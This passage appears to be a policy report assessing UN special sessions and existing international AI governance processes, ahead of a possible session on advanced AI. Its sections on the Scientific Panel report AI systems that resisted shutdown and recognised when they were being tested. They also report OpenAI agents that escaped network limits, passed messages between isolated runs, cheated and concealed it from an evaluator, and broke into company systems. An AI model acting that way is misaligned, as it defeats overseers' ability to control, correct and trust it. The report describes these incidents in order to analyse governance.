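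| Agreement of the states that matter most | Failed: no text to agree on, and the United States abstained even on the arrangements | Passed on paper: adopted without a vote |
| New money | Failed: an appeal for $28 billion, but no agreed sum | Not established |
| A new or changed institution | Failed: COVAX came earlier, and the treaty talks went to the WHO | Not established; the treaty's conference already existed |
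| Regular reporting | Failed | No credit for the treaty's reviews, which began years earlier |
| Measurable change in the problem | None that can be credited to the session | Not established, and hard to separate from the treaty's effects |

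## Which features went with results, and would another kind of meeting have done as well?

Fourteen special sessions, including the one on corruption, can be assessed against the six tests. In the table below, "on paper" means governments adopted a text together without clear agreement on what it required of them. "Open" means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Session | Dated commitment | Key states agreed | New money | Institution | Reporting | Credit for change |
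|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economy, 1974 | No | No | No | No | Partly | None |
| World economy, 1975 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little |
| Disarmament, 1978 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Small share |
| World economy, 1980 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | None |
| Disarmament, 1982 | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Disarmament, 1988 | No | No | No | No | No | None |
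| Drugs, 1990 | No | On paper | No | Partly | No | None |
| Environment, 1997 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | None |
| Drugs, 1998 | Partly | On paper | No | No | Yes | None |
| AIDS, 2001 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Modest share |
| Children, 2002 | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Small share |
| Drugs, 2016 | No | No | No | No | Partly | None |
| COVID-19, 2020 | No | No | No | No | No | None |
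| Corruption, 2021 | Open | On paper | Open | Open | No | Open |

### What the better sessions had in common

Only the sessions on AIDS and children and the 1978 session on disarmament can be given a real share of the credit for a change in the problem they addressed, and the case for the disarmament session is the weakest. All three created or changed an institution, at least in part, and made some precise commitments. None of the seven sessions that left institutions unchanged can be given any credit for such a change.

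Money is a less consistent sign of results. It followed the sessions on AIDS and children, but the 1975 and 1980 sessions also raised a little, with almost no effect. The 1978 session raised hardly any, and its useful product was a negotiating forum, which costs very little compared with treating millions of patients.

Regular reporting did not distinguish the sessions that got results from those that didn't. Governments reported in full after four sessions, and after two of them (environment in 1997 and drugs in 1998) the reports mostly recorded failure. Governments reporting on themselves can also hide violations. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues compared five security agreements and concluded that inspection powers had been vital to the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies. The Biological Weapons Convention relied on its members' word, and the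 Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Inspectors can miss things too, as they did with Iran's hidden nuclear work, which an Iranian opposition group revealed in 2002. None of the 14 special sessions gave anyone a right to inspect.

Adoption without a vote does not show whether a session got results, since governments adopted the main texts of both good and bad sessions that way. It mattered more whether the states that had to act accepted the part of the text that required action. In 1978, for example, China and France objected to central passages on weapons but took their seats in the new forum.

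### Could something else explain the pattern?

Chance could produce much of this pattern. Leaving out the corruption session, there are 13 cases, and six of them changed an institution at least partly. There are 286 ways to pick three sessions out of 13, and 20 of those picks fall entirely within the six. So if the three credited sessions had been drawn at random, they would all have had this feature 7% of the time. But the table has five features that could have matched. If each had the same 7% chance and they were independent, at least one would match about 30% of the time.

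Precise commitments match results equally well, but this adds little evidence because five of the six sessions that made them also changed an institution. The cases are also not independent, since three sessions dealt with drugs under the same treaties and are closer to one observation than to three. The table leaves out 18 of the 32 sessions, mostly those on territorial disputes, budgets and reviews of earlier conferences.

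A stronger rival explanation is that results depended on the problem each session addressed. The 1997 session on the environment and the 2002 session on children both reviewed an earlier summit and had regular reporting, but only the session on children had a problem that governments could reduce cheaply without hurting a powerful industry. The sessions on drugs also support this explanation. Governments set deadlines and reported under the 1998 session but not the 1990 one, and neither session reduced the drug problem.

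Outside funding may explain even more. Donors paid for much of the progress after the 2001 and 2002 sessions, and they could have caused both the reporting and the results, with the sessions adding only a little to either.

Anyone who knows that a session failed is also likely to judge its promises more harshly. Despite these problems, having a body with a definite task after the meeting seems close to necessary for results, though it is clearly not sufficient. Where rich or powerful states opposed the substance, no feature of the session made up for that.

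None of the features in the table is unique to special sessions. In recent years the Assembly has used three other routes to deal with subjects about as difficult.

### Two high-level meetings on drug-resistant infections

Antimicrobial resistance occurs when bacteria and other microbes stop responding to drugs that used to kill them. In December 2015 the Assembly decided to hold a high-level meeting on it, and held it nine months later, according to the UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2016). The United Nations' *Interagency Coordination Group on Antimicrobial Resistance* records that the Secretary-General then set up a coordination group of UN agencies, as governments had asked. In 2019 that group recommended an independent panel to assess the evidence on resistance.

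The number of countries with a national plan on antimicrobial resistance rose from 79 in 2017 to 170 in 2024, according to WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH's *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2025). But WHO had already asked for such plans in 2015, so the rise is only partly due to the 2016 meeting. And in 2024 only 18 countries had a line for the plan in their national budget.

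The second meeting, on 26 September 2024, took just six months to arrange. In the UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance* (2024), governments made firmer promises than at most special sessions.

| Commitment | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer deaths associated with resistant bacteria than in 2019 | 2030 | Latest estimate is for 2021 |
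| Funded national plans in at least 60% of countries, helped by $100 million in international money | 2030 | Estimates of about 10% and 22% |
| 95% of countries taking part in a yearly survey | 2030 | Already 96% in 2024 |
| Updated global action plan | 2026 | Adopted in May 2026 |
| Independent evidence panel | 2025 | Not yet set up in November 2026 |

Two of these targets are easier than they look. Governments gave themselves six years to meet the target for survey participation and met it the same year they set it. The target for deaths is a 10% cut from the 2019 figure of 4.95 million, to about 4.46 million. A later study estimated 4.71 million deaths in 2021, already 5% below the 2019 figure. The two studies may not be comparable, but if they are, nearly half of the promised reduction had already happened by 2021, three years before governments promised it.

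Funding is again the weak point. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) cites a draft ministerial text that puts the share of national plans with adequate finance at about 10%. Tribune Online's *Africa seeks increased funding to tackle antimicrobial resistance* cites a WHO assessment that 22% of countries have secured all the funding they need. The two figures probably measure different things, but both are far below 60%.

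Progress on institutions was mixed. Health ministers and their delegates adopted the new action plan on time, according to WHO's *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026). The plan isn't binding, but WHO's director-general will report on it in 2027, 2029 and 2031, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*. The evidence panel is late. The four agencies wanted it working by the end of 2025, but in *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026), published in November, Global Strategy Lab still expected them to establish it "later this year". The agencies have at least written the panel's terms of reference and conflict-of-interest rules.

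The number of African countries with a working system for coordinating health, farming and environment ministries rose from 15 in 2023 to 29 in 2026, according to allAfrica's *WHO Seeks Urgent Implementation of Action Plans Across 47 African Countries* (2026). The count starts before the second meeting and has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the meeting caused the rise. *From dialogue to progress* (2026), a brief from the antibiotic resistance network ReAct, describes unclear mandates and gaps in accountability in the follow-up. GHTC, a coalition that promotes health research, objected that the next review, in 2029, leaves too little time to correct course.

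A special session would probably have added little. It would have brought together the same governments, with the same shortage of money, and probably taken longer to prepare. The AIDS declarations support this view, since the Assembly used a high-level meeting rather than a special session to set its first numerical target for treatment and to name the groups most at risk for the first time.

### A nuclear ban without the nuclear powers

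In December 2016, after two decades of deadlock in Geneva, the Assembly voted to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Delegates met for about four weeks in 2017 and could decide by majority. They adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The treaty came into force in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

Under the treaty, members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. They must also help people harmed by past use and testing, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty also has a procedure for nuclear-armed states, though no state has used it. Such a state would have to submit, within 60 days, a plan with deadlines for eliminating its weapons programme under verification,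 according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

The treaty had 75 parties by its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The parties agreed on a programme to match communities damaged by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund. They also called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command systems.

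The treaty's supporters did not expect these states to sign soon. They argue that a legal ban makes the weapons harder to defend in public and so puts pressure on governments and their allies over time. At the conference, the campaign leader Melissa Parke credited the treaty with influencing a new British inquiry into test veterans and a wider French compensation law. The timing is consistent with her claim, but both measures concern old tests and do not affect current arsenals. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the world's stock of warheads is likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February.

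Including the nuclear powers has not worked better. Five of them belong to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose review conferences decide by consensus. At the 2026 conference, diplomats from 130 states ended four weeks of talks in May without an agreed document (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Neither that conference nor the treaty that a majority wrote without the nuclear-armed states removed a warhead.

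### Five years of talks on cybercrime

A committee open to every member state negotiated the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The Assembly created the committee by a divided vote in December 2019, on a Russian proposal that the United States and the European Union opposed. More than 150 countries took part in the talks. Five years after the vote, the Assembly adopted the text by consensus (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, 2026).

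Members of the convention must outlaw offences such as hacking, online fraud and the grooming of children, and must help one another obtain electronic evidence. Because data can be deleted quickly, a country can use 24-hour contact points to ask another to preserve it immediately while the formal request goes through.

Seventy-two states signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025, and the total had reached 95 by November 2026, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). The signatories include Russia, China, Iran, Britain, France and Germany. The United States did not sign in Hanoi and told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty". Updates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* up to late September 2026 show no American signature.

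A year after the signing ceremony, only three states had ratified the UN Convention against Cybercrime, namely Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* explains that the convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime had predicted after the ceremony that reaching 40 should not take long.

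According to the Dutch Treaty Database, these three also refused to be bound by the clause that lets members take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar opted out of three more articles, which cover child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Even when a treaty is binding, governments can sometimes opt out of parts of it.

The convention may add less than its membership suggests, because many of its signatories already had an alternative. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention dates from 2001 and is open to countries outside Europe. It had 82 parties in June 2026 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026). The new treaty would matter most for cooperation with states that never joined the old one, such as Russia and China. Human rights groups worry about those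 same states because they fear that governments will use requests for evidence to pursue critics abroad.

Disputes over such groups' access have continued since the Assembly adopted the text. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on whether and how outsiders may take part in the convention's future conferences (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Governments are already considering a supplementary protocol, although nobody has yet applied the convention.

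### What is left for a special session to add

| Route | From decision to text | Who accepted it | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level meeting on resistance, 2016 | Nine months | All members, by consensus | A coordination group and more national plans |
| High-level meeting on resistance, 2024 | Six months | All members, by consensus | An updated action plan, a late panel and little money |
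| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Under seven months | 75 parties, none with nuclear weapons | A programme for test victims, no effect on arsenals |
| Cybercrime convention, 2024 | Five years | 95 signatories, three of them bound once it takes effect | None in law |

Supporters of a special session usually cite its single subject, full membership, fixed date and political visibility. Full membership is no advantage over the alternatives, since every UN member could take part in those too. A fixed date is little advantage, since high-level meetings also have one and special sessions have sometimes been held later than planned.

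Limiting a session to a single subject matters more if governments use the time. In 1978 they spent five weeks in New York and reorganised several disarmament bodies at once, which they could not have done in a one-day meeting between other engagements. But recent special sessions have lasted two or three days. The last two to adopt a declaration, on drugs and corruption, were in effect longer high-level meetings, because the text was finished before delegates arrived.

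Visibility is the best remaining argument for a special session, though the hardest to measure. Special sessions are rare, and their dates can give campaigners something to organise around, as the march of 1982 showed. The AIDS session drew 26 heads of state or government to New York in June, when they had no other reason to be there. At a high-level meeting in September, leaders divide their attention among several events and a week of speeches. But rarity did not bring most leaders to the COVID-19 session in person, and they sent videos instead.

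A special session costs the UN little extra money, but it takes up more of diplomats' time, which is hardest on small missions. A high-level meeting can agree on targets, a scientific panel or a review date just as well as a special session, and sooner. A binding text needs a negotiating committee, which the Assembly can create by an ordinary resolution. A special session makes most sense when governments need several days together to settle a dispute that cuts across existing UN bodies, and when the states that matter most are ready to bargain.

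## What do international processes on AI already do?

A special session on AI would have to fit around existing processes. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference on how to govern it, and the Security Council has begun to discuss the most capable systems. Outside the UN, governments meet at AI summits, and the United States and China deal with each other directly. Because nearly all of this dates from the past three years or so, there is plenty of evidence about the documents and votes these processes have produced but very little about their effects.

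### Two resolutions and a compact in 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, according to UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Governments called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and asked one another not to use systems that violate human rights. That July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on giving developing countries better access to AI. 140 countries supported it, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

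Both resolutions passed without a vote, and the United States and China each supported the other's text. They deal only with civilian AI, as Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* points out. Neither created an institution or raised money. Today they are mainly evidence that the two leading AI powers could still agree on general wording at the UN in 2024.

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Much of the compact is about internet access, data and online safety, but governments also agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on governing it. They asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways to pay for AI skills and equipment in poorer countries. The compact isn't legally binding, and governments plan to review it at a high-level meeting during the Assembly session that opens in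 September 2027.

The Assembly set up the promised panel and dialogue through resolution 79/325, which it adopted on 26 August 2025 after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus behind the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's first report came out about 21 months after governments agreed to the idea. That is slow compared with the pace of AI development, but it took less time than preparing for the most recent special sessions on drugs and on corruption.

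### Forty experts and a vote of 117 to 2

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They publish a report each year and shorter briefs when they see a need, and their co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they cannot cover military uses of AI.

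Secretary-General António Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, AP (2026) reported. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, and the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote.

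Ukraine objected to only one of the experts, a Russian whom it linked to a state-owned bank. The United States objected to the whole Panel, which its delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Panel nevertheless has two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. When they briefed the Assembly in June, Ressa said that the need for consensus among 40 scientists had made the text of the coming report more moderate. She said governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Bengio asked governments to keep paying for meetings in person, because the members had met that way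 only once, in Madrid in April.

### What the Panel reported in July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had less than five months to write its preliminary report, which it published on 1 July. The panel described an industry concentrated in very few places. It estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

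The Panel also cited a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Methods for controlling highly autonomous systems had not kept up. In laboratory tests, some systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and leading models were getting better at recognising when someone was testing them. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards.

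The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes of ethics, but found little evidence about which ones work. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can either act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. This is a harder version of the problem researchers face with treaties, because AI can change a great deal in the years it takes to evaluate a policy.

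The Panel can't order a company to hand over data or let anyone inspect a model, so it depends on what others publish. It also can't recommend a policy, although it came close in July when it called a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, companies and scientists. As a UN body, the Panel might be expected to favor that option. Its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations.

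### The September brief on loss of control

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. (An agent is an AI system that can plan and act on its own, using the tools it has.) The agents got around limits on their network access and passed messages between test runs that were supposed to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

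On 21 September the Panel published its first brief, on this incident. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen. It made no recommendations, but described how fields such as aviation handle dangerous systems, for example by reporting incidents and layering safeguards.

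Four months earlier, the Panel had seemed unlikely to publish anything of the kind. In May, Jerome Glenn, a futurist who campaigns for a special session on AGI, prepared slides for a group of former Assembly presidents. In the slides, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), he relayed a message from Bengio that the Panel had "unfortunately no AGI working group". Bengio wrote that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and human rights, and that some, including ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, resisted anything "more hypothetical". He expected the July report to mention deception by AI but not loss of control as a plausible result.

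Bengio was too pessimistic about the report. In July the Panel listed loss of control among the prominent risks, and in September it devoted a brief to the subject. But he was right about the working groups. None of the seven is on AGI, though their subjects range from economics to child safety. One group covers loss of control along with cybersecurity and the environment.

In July the Panel's members named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for briefs, but they wrote about the OpenAI incident within about two months of the break-in at Hugging Face. This shows that the Panel can respond quickly once something has happened. It doesn't show that the members had changed their minds about hypothetical risks, because by September they had a real case to study. They may still be reluctant to study systems that nobody has built yet, which is much of what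 advocates of a session on AGI want.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel drew the wrong lesson from the incident. They say it treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical problem and played down the company's legal liability. They also question why the Panel started with this incident and complain that the Panel's workings are opaque. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed a scientific panel.

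The two sides are closer on the facts than this suggests. The Panel's press release acknowledges that the immediate lesson was about neglected security practices. It treats the agents' goals as the more serious concern because better security might not hold once agents can understand safeguards and plan around them. Both points could be true of the same incident. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it could hardly have recommended making OpenAI pay, but it could have said more about liability as an option.

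### Two days of dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference for governments, companies, scientists and campaign groups. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. They reported more than 4,000 participants, 1,500 written submissions and 24 side events, according to a transcript of the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. About 170 of the UN's 193 members took part. Guterres had told the co-chairs that more than 100 countries had no involvement in international work on AI not long before.

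The Assembly had given the Dialogue seven topics and two days, but had not asked it to negotiate a text. When a reporter asked whether there would be a joint statement, Griselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, said the co-chairs would write a summary. She also pointed to a new AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and others list projects already under way so that partners can find them. The hub could be useful to a ministry looking for help, but it creates no commitments.

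The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, could produce more. López said governments would then decide on "common understandings" about AI governance, using the co-chairs' summary and the Panel's work as a starting point. The review of the Global Digital Compact will follow, involving the same governments and covering much the same subject. A special session on AI in 2027 or 2028 would therefore fall close to two meetings already planned.

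Guterres also told the Geneva meeting that he was about to send the Assembly his recommendations for a global AI fund. The Assembly's president at the time, Annalena Baerbock, expected the fund to exist before the New York meeting but could not say how large it would be. "Money is hardly the challenge," she said. Zambia evidently disagreed in November, when it complained that nobody had secured the funds poorer countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

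### The Security Council hears from AI companies

AI was a side issue at the UN until recently. In September 2022 only five delegations raised it in the Assembly's yearly debate, while in 2026 it came up in 128 of 194 speeches, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

In the same week, on 23 September 2026, France's foreign minister chaired a Security Council meeting on the most advanced AI models. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke, as did Bengio, who told members that the dangers were "real and imminent" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). *UN Security Council hears AI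 lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for governments to license the most powerful models.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most specific requests. He asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what models can do, and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador also favoured stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms, but the American representative opposed any global regulator.

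The meeting was a briefing, so members did not negotiate a decision. The Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it will probably act on AI only if both governments agree. The Council heard more evidence in November, when a Microsoft executive said that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security flaw into a working attack, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

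### A split over a Russian draft

The Assembly's Second Committee deals with economic and development questions and includes every member state. On 24 November 2026 it voted on a Russian draft with an innocuous title about supporting the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, China and India voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The 13-point draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, opposes a monopoly by a few countries and companies, and calls for wider access for developing countries.

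The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, but reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47, while Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and other Russian outlets give 42. EconoTimes also gives 47 for a vote on trade in the same committee, so it may have copied the number from one vote to the other.

Many of the 57 had supported the Panel and the Dialogue from the start. Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the European Union's members voted against the draft alongside the United States, but for different reasons. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the EU thought the draft would prejudge the review of the Global Digital Compact. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates they had already given the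 two bodies.

The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December. The draft received 58% of the votes cast for or against it in the committee, which is enough for an ordinary resolution but not for one that needs a two-thirds majority.

| Date | What governments decided at the UN | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | No vote |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on access for developing countries | No vote |
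| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No vote |
| August 2025 | Terms of the Panel and the Dialogue | No vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117 to 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue, in committee | 79 to 57 |

Consensus on AI at the UN lasted less than two years. As with AIDS and drugs, governments now call votes on texts they would once have adopted without a vote. The table doesn't prove that support for the UN's work on AI has collapsed, because the votes were on different questions. A similar text from Mexico or Singapore might have won much more support than one from Russia.

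### Military AI has its own talks

Governments kept military AI out of all the texts in the table and handle it in disarmament bodies instead. In late 2025 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Talks on weapons that use AI to select and attack targets have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty. In November 2026 governments postponed the question of regulating them to 2028, according to 72news.ru.

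The division between civilian and military AI is awkward because the same model can write software for a hospital or find weaknesses in an enemy's power grid. The Panel excluded some biological and chemical risks from its July report because they are partly military. A special session could in principle cover both civilian and military uses, but governments chose the split deliberately, and it probably made consensus on the Panel easier.

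### Summits and a second scientific report

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host country chooses the guests and the theme. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out how they would judge when a model was too dangerous to develop or release. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts shifted the emphasis to investment and public benefit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration.

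Summits can move faster than the UN because the host doesn't need the agreement of 193 governments, and companies can make promises directly. But the summit series has no charter or permanent staff, and nobody is assigned to check whether companies keep their promises. In its July report, the Panel called the summits and other existing venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

The series has had one lasting product, a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. It is now called the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio also chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the UN, nominated advisers (International AI Safety Report, 2026). The report covers general-purpose AI and its risks in more depth than the Panel could manage in five months, and the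 Panel cites it repeatedly. But every UN member had a say in creating the Panel, which may matter more to a government in Africa or Latin America than the report's greater depth.

Other groups do more technical work. National AI safety institutes compare ways of testing models through a shared network. Engineers write voluntary standards in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. In May 2026 Singapore brought researchers together to agree on which safety problems most need work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) lists the resulting priorities but sets no rules.

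### Deals among smaller groups

More than 20 leaders, most of them European, have called for mandatory safeguards on AI. These safeguards will have legal force only where governments write them into law. The EU has already done some of this with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. In 2024, the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. It gives the states that join considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

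The United States and China have worked bilaterally. Before President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Washington on 24 September 2026, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, The Korea Times reported. Two weeks later, the Center on International Cooperation described the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents. Such a deal could still be valuable if it stops one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It is also the only arrangement on incidents that includes both countries whose companies build nearly all the leading models.

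Other countries have no place in an arrangement between Washington and Beijing. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. The breach happened in June, but the government learned of it only in September. A US-China arrangement would not have entitled Australia to be told sooner.

Britain will chair the Group of 20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of its programme. The group includes the United States, China and most other large economies, so it could bring together the governments with the most influence over AI without involving all 193 UN members. Its declarations aren't binding, and because it works by consensus, the United States and China can each block a text, as they can in the Security Council. Britain has not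 yet said what it wants the group to agree on.

### What nobody does yet

Most of these processes produce evidence or discussion, and several now do so for nearly every country. They have achieved much less on what Amodei asked the Security Council for, most clearly on incident reporting. The Panel observed in September that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but the monitor relies largely on news reports, which miss incidents that companies keep secret.

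Verification is further off. It includes both testing whether an AI system behaves as its developer intends and checking whether a government or company is keeping an agreement. The Panel called testing AI systems an open challenge, and there is no international agreement on the most capable models yet, so there is no compliance to check. National institutes test some models before release, usually because the developer has agreed, but none has a right comparable to that of nuclear inspectors to enter a site in another country.

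| Function | Who performs it now | Does anyone do it for all countries? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Scientific Panel, International AI Safety Report | Yes, for civilian AI |
| Discussion | Global Dialogue, AI summits, Security Council | Yes, through the Dialogue |
| Standards | Standards bodies, network of safety institutes | Partly: voluntary technical standards, but no common limits on dangerous capabilities |
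| Incident notice | United States and China with each other, EU regulators, the OECD's monitor | Nobody |
| Verification | National institutes, mostly with the developer's consent | Nobody |
| Binding rules | The EU, national governments, parties to the Council of Europe's treaty | Nobody |
| Funds | Individual governments, companies and foundations | Nobody yet: the UN's fund is still a plan |

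## Who has called for a special session on advanced AI, and what could it add?

The best argument for a special session is that nobody yet handles incident reports, verification or binding rules on AI for all countries. The people who have called for one, in four documents, were mostly prompted by a different concern, that international bodies were busy with today's AI and neglecting AGI.

| Date | Who wrote | To whom | Main request |
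|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 230 political, business and academic figures | The Assembly's president | A session, and a committee to draft a convention |
| May 2025 | Nine experts, for a council of former Assembly presidents | The Assembly's president | A session on four proposals |
| March 2026 | More than 30 people, through the Club of Rome | The Assembly's president, the Secretary-General, the UN's technology envoy and the Scientific Panel's co-chairs | Briefings on the 2025 report, then a session |
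| May 2026 | Jerome Glenn | The former presidents | A discussion of next steps, including a request by governments |

These four calls are more like one call repeated, because Glenn is connected to all of them. He runs the Millennium Project, a futures research network that organised the first letter. He also chaired the nine experts, signed the Club of Rome's letter and wrote the May 2026 briefing.

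According to The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), the first signatories wanted the session to create a "committee of the willing". The committee would draft a convention, with one part on specialised AI and another on AGI, that could lead to a new UN agency.

The 2025 expert group included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lan Xue of China. It is separate from the UN's Scientific Panel, which Bengio now co-chairs. The experts argued that governments should start building institutions at once, because this takes years and several forms of AGI could appear before 2030. They feared an irreversible loss of human control over AGI, help for people building weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and banks, and extreme concentration of wealth and power.

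The Club of Rome, a think tank best known for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), published the third call. Its title, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), is misleading. The letter itself, reprinted in *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026), asks for an ordinary special session, not an emergency one. Its signatories said the Scientific Panel would need a full year to produce its first results, but the Panel published its preliminary report three and a half months later.

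### A council of former presidents

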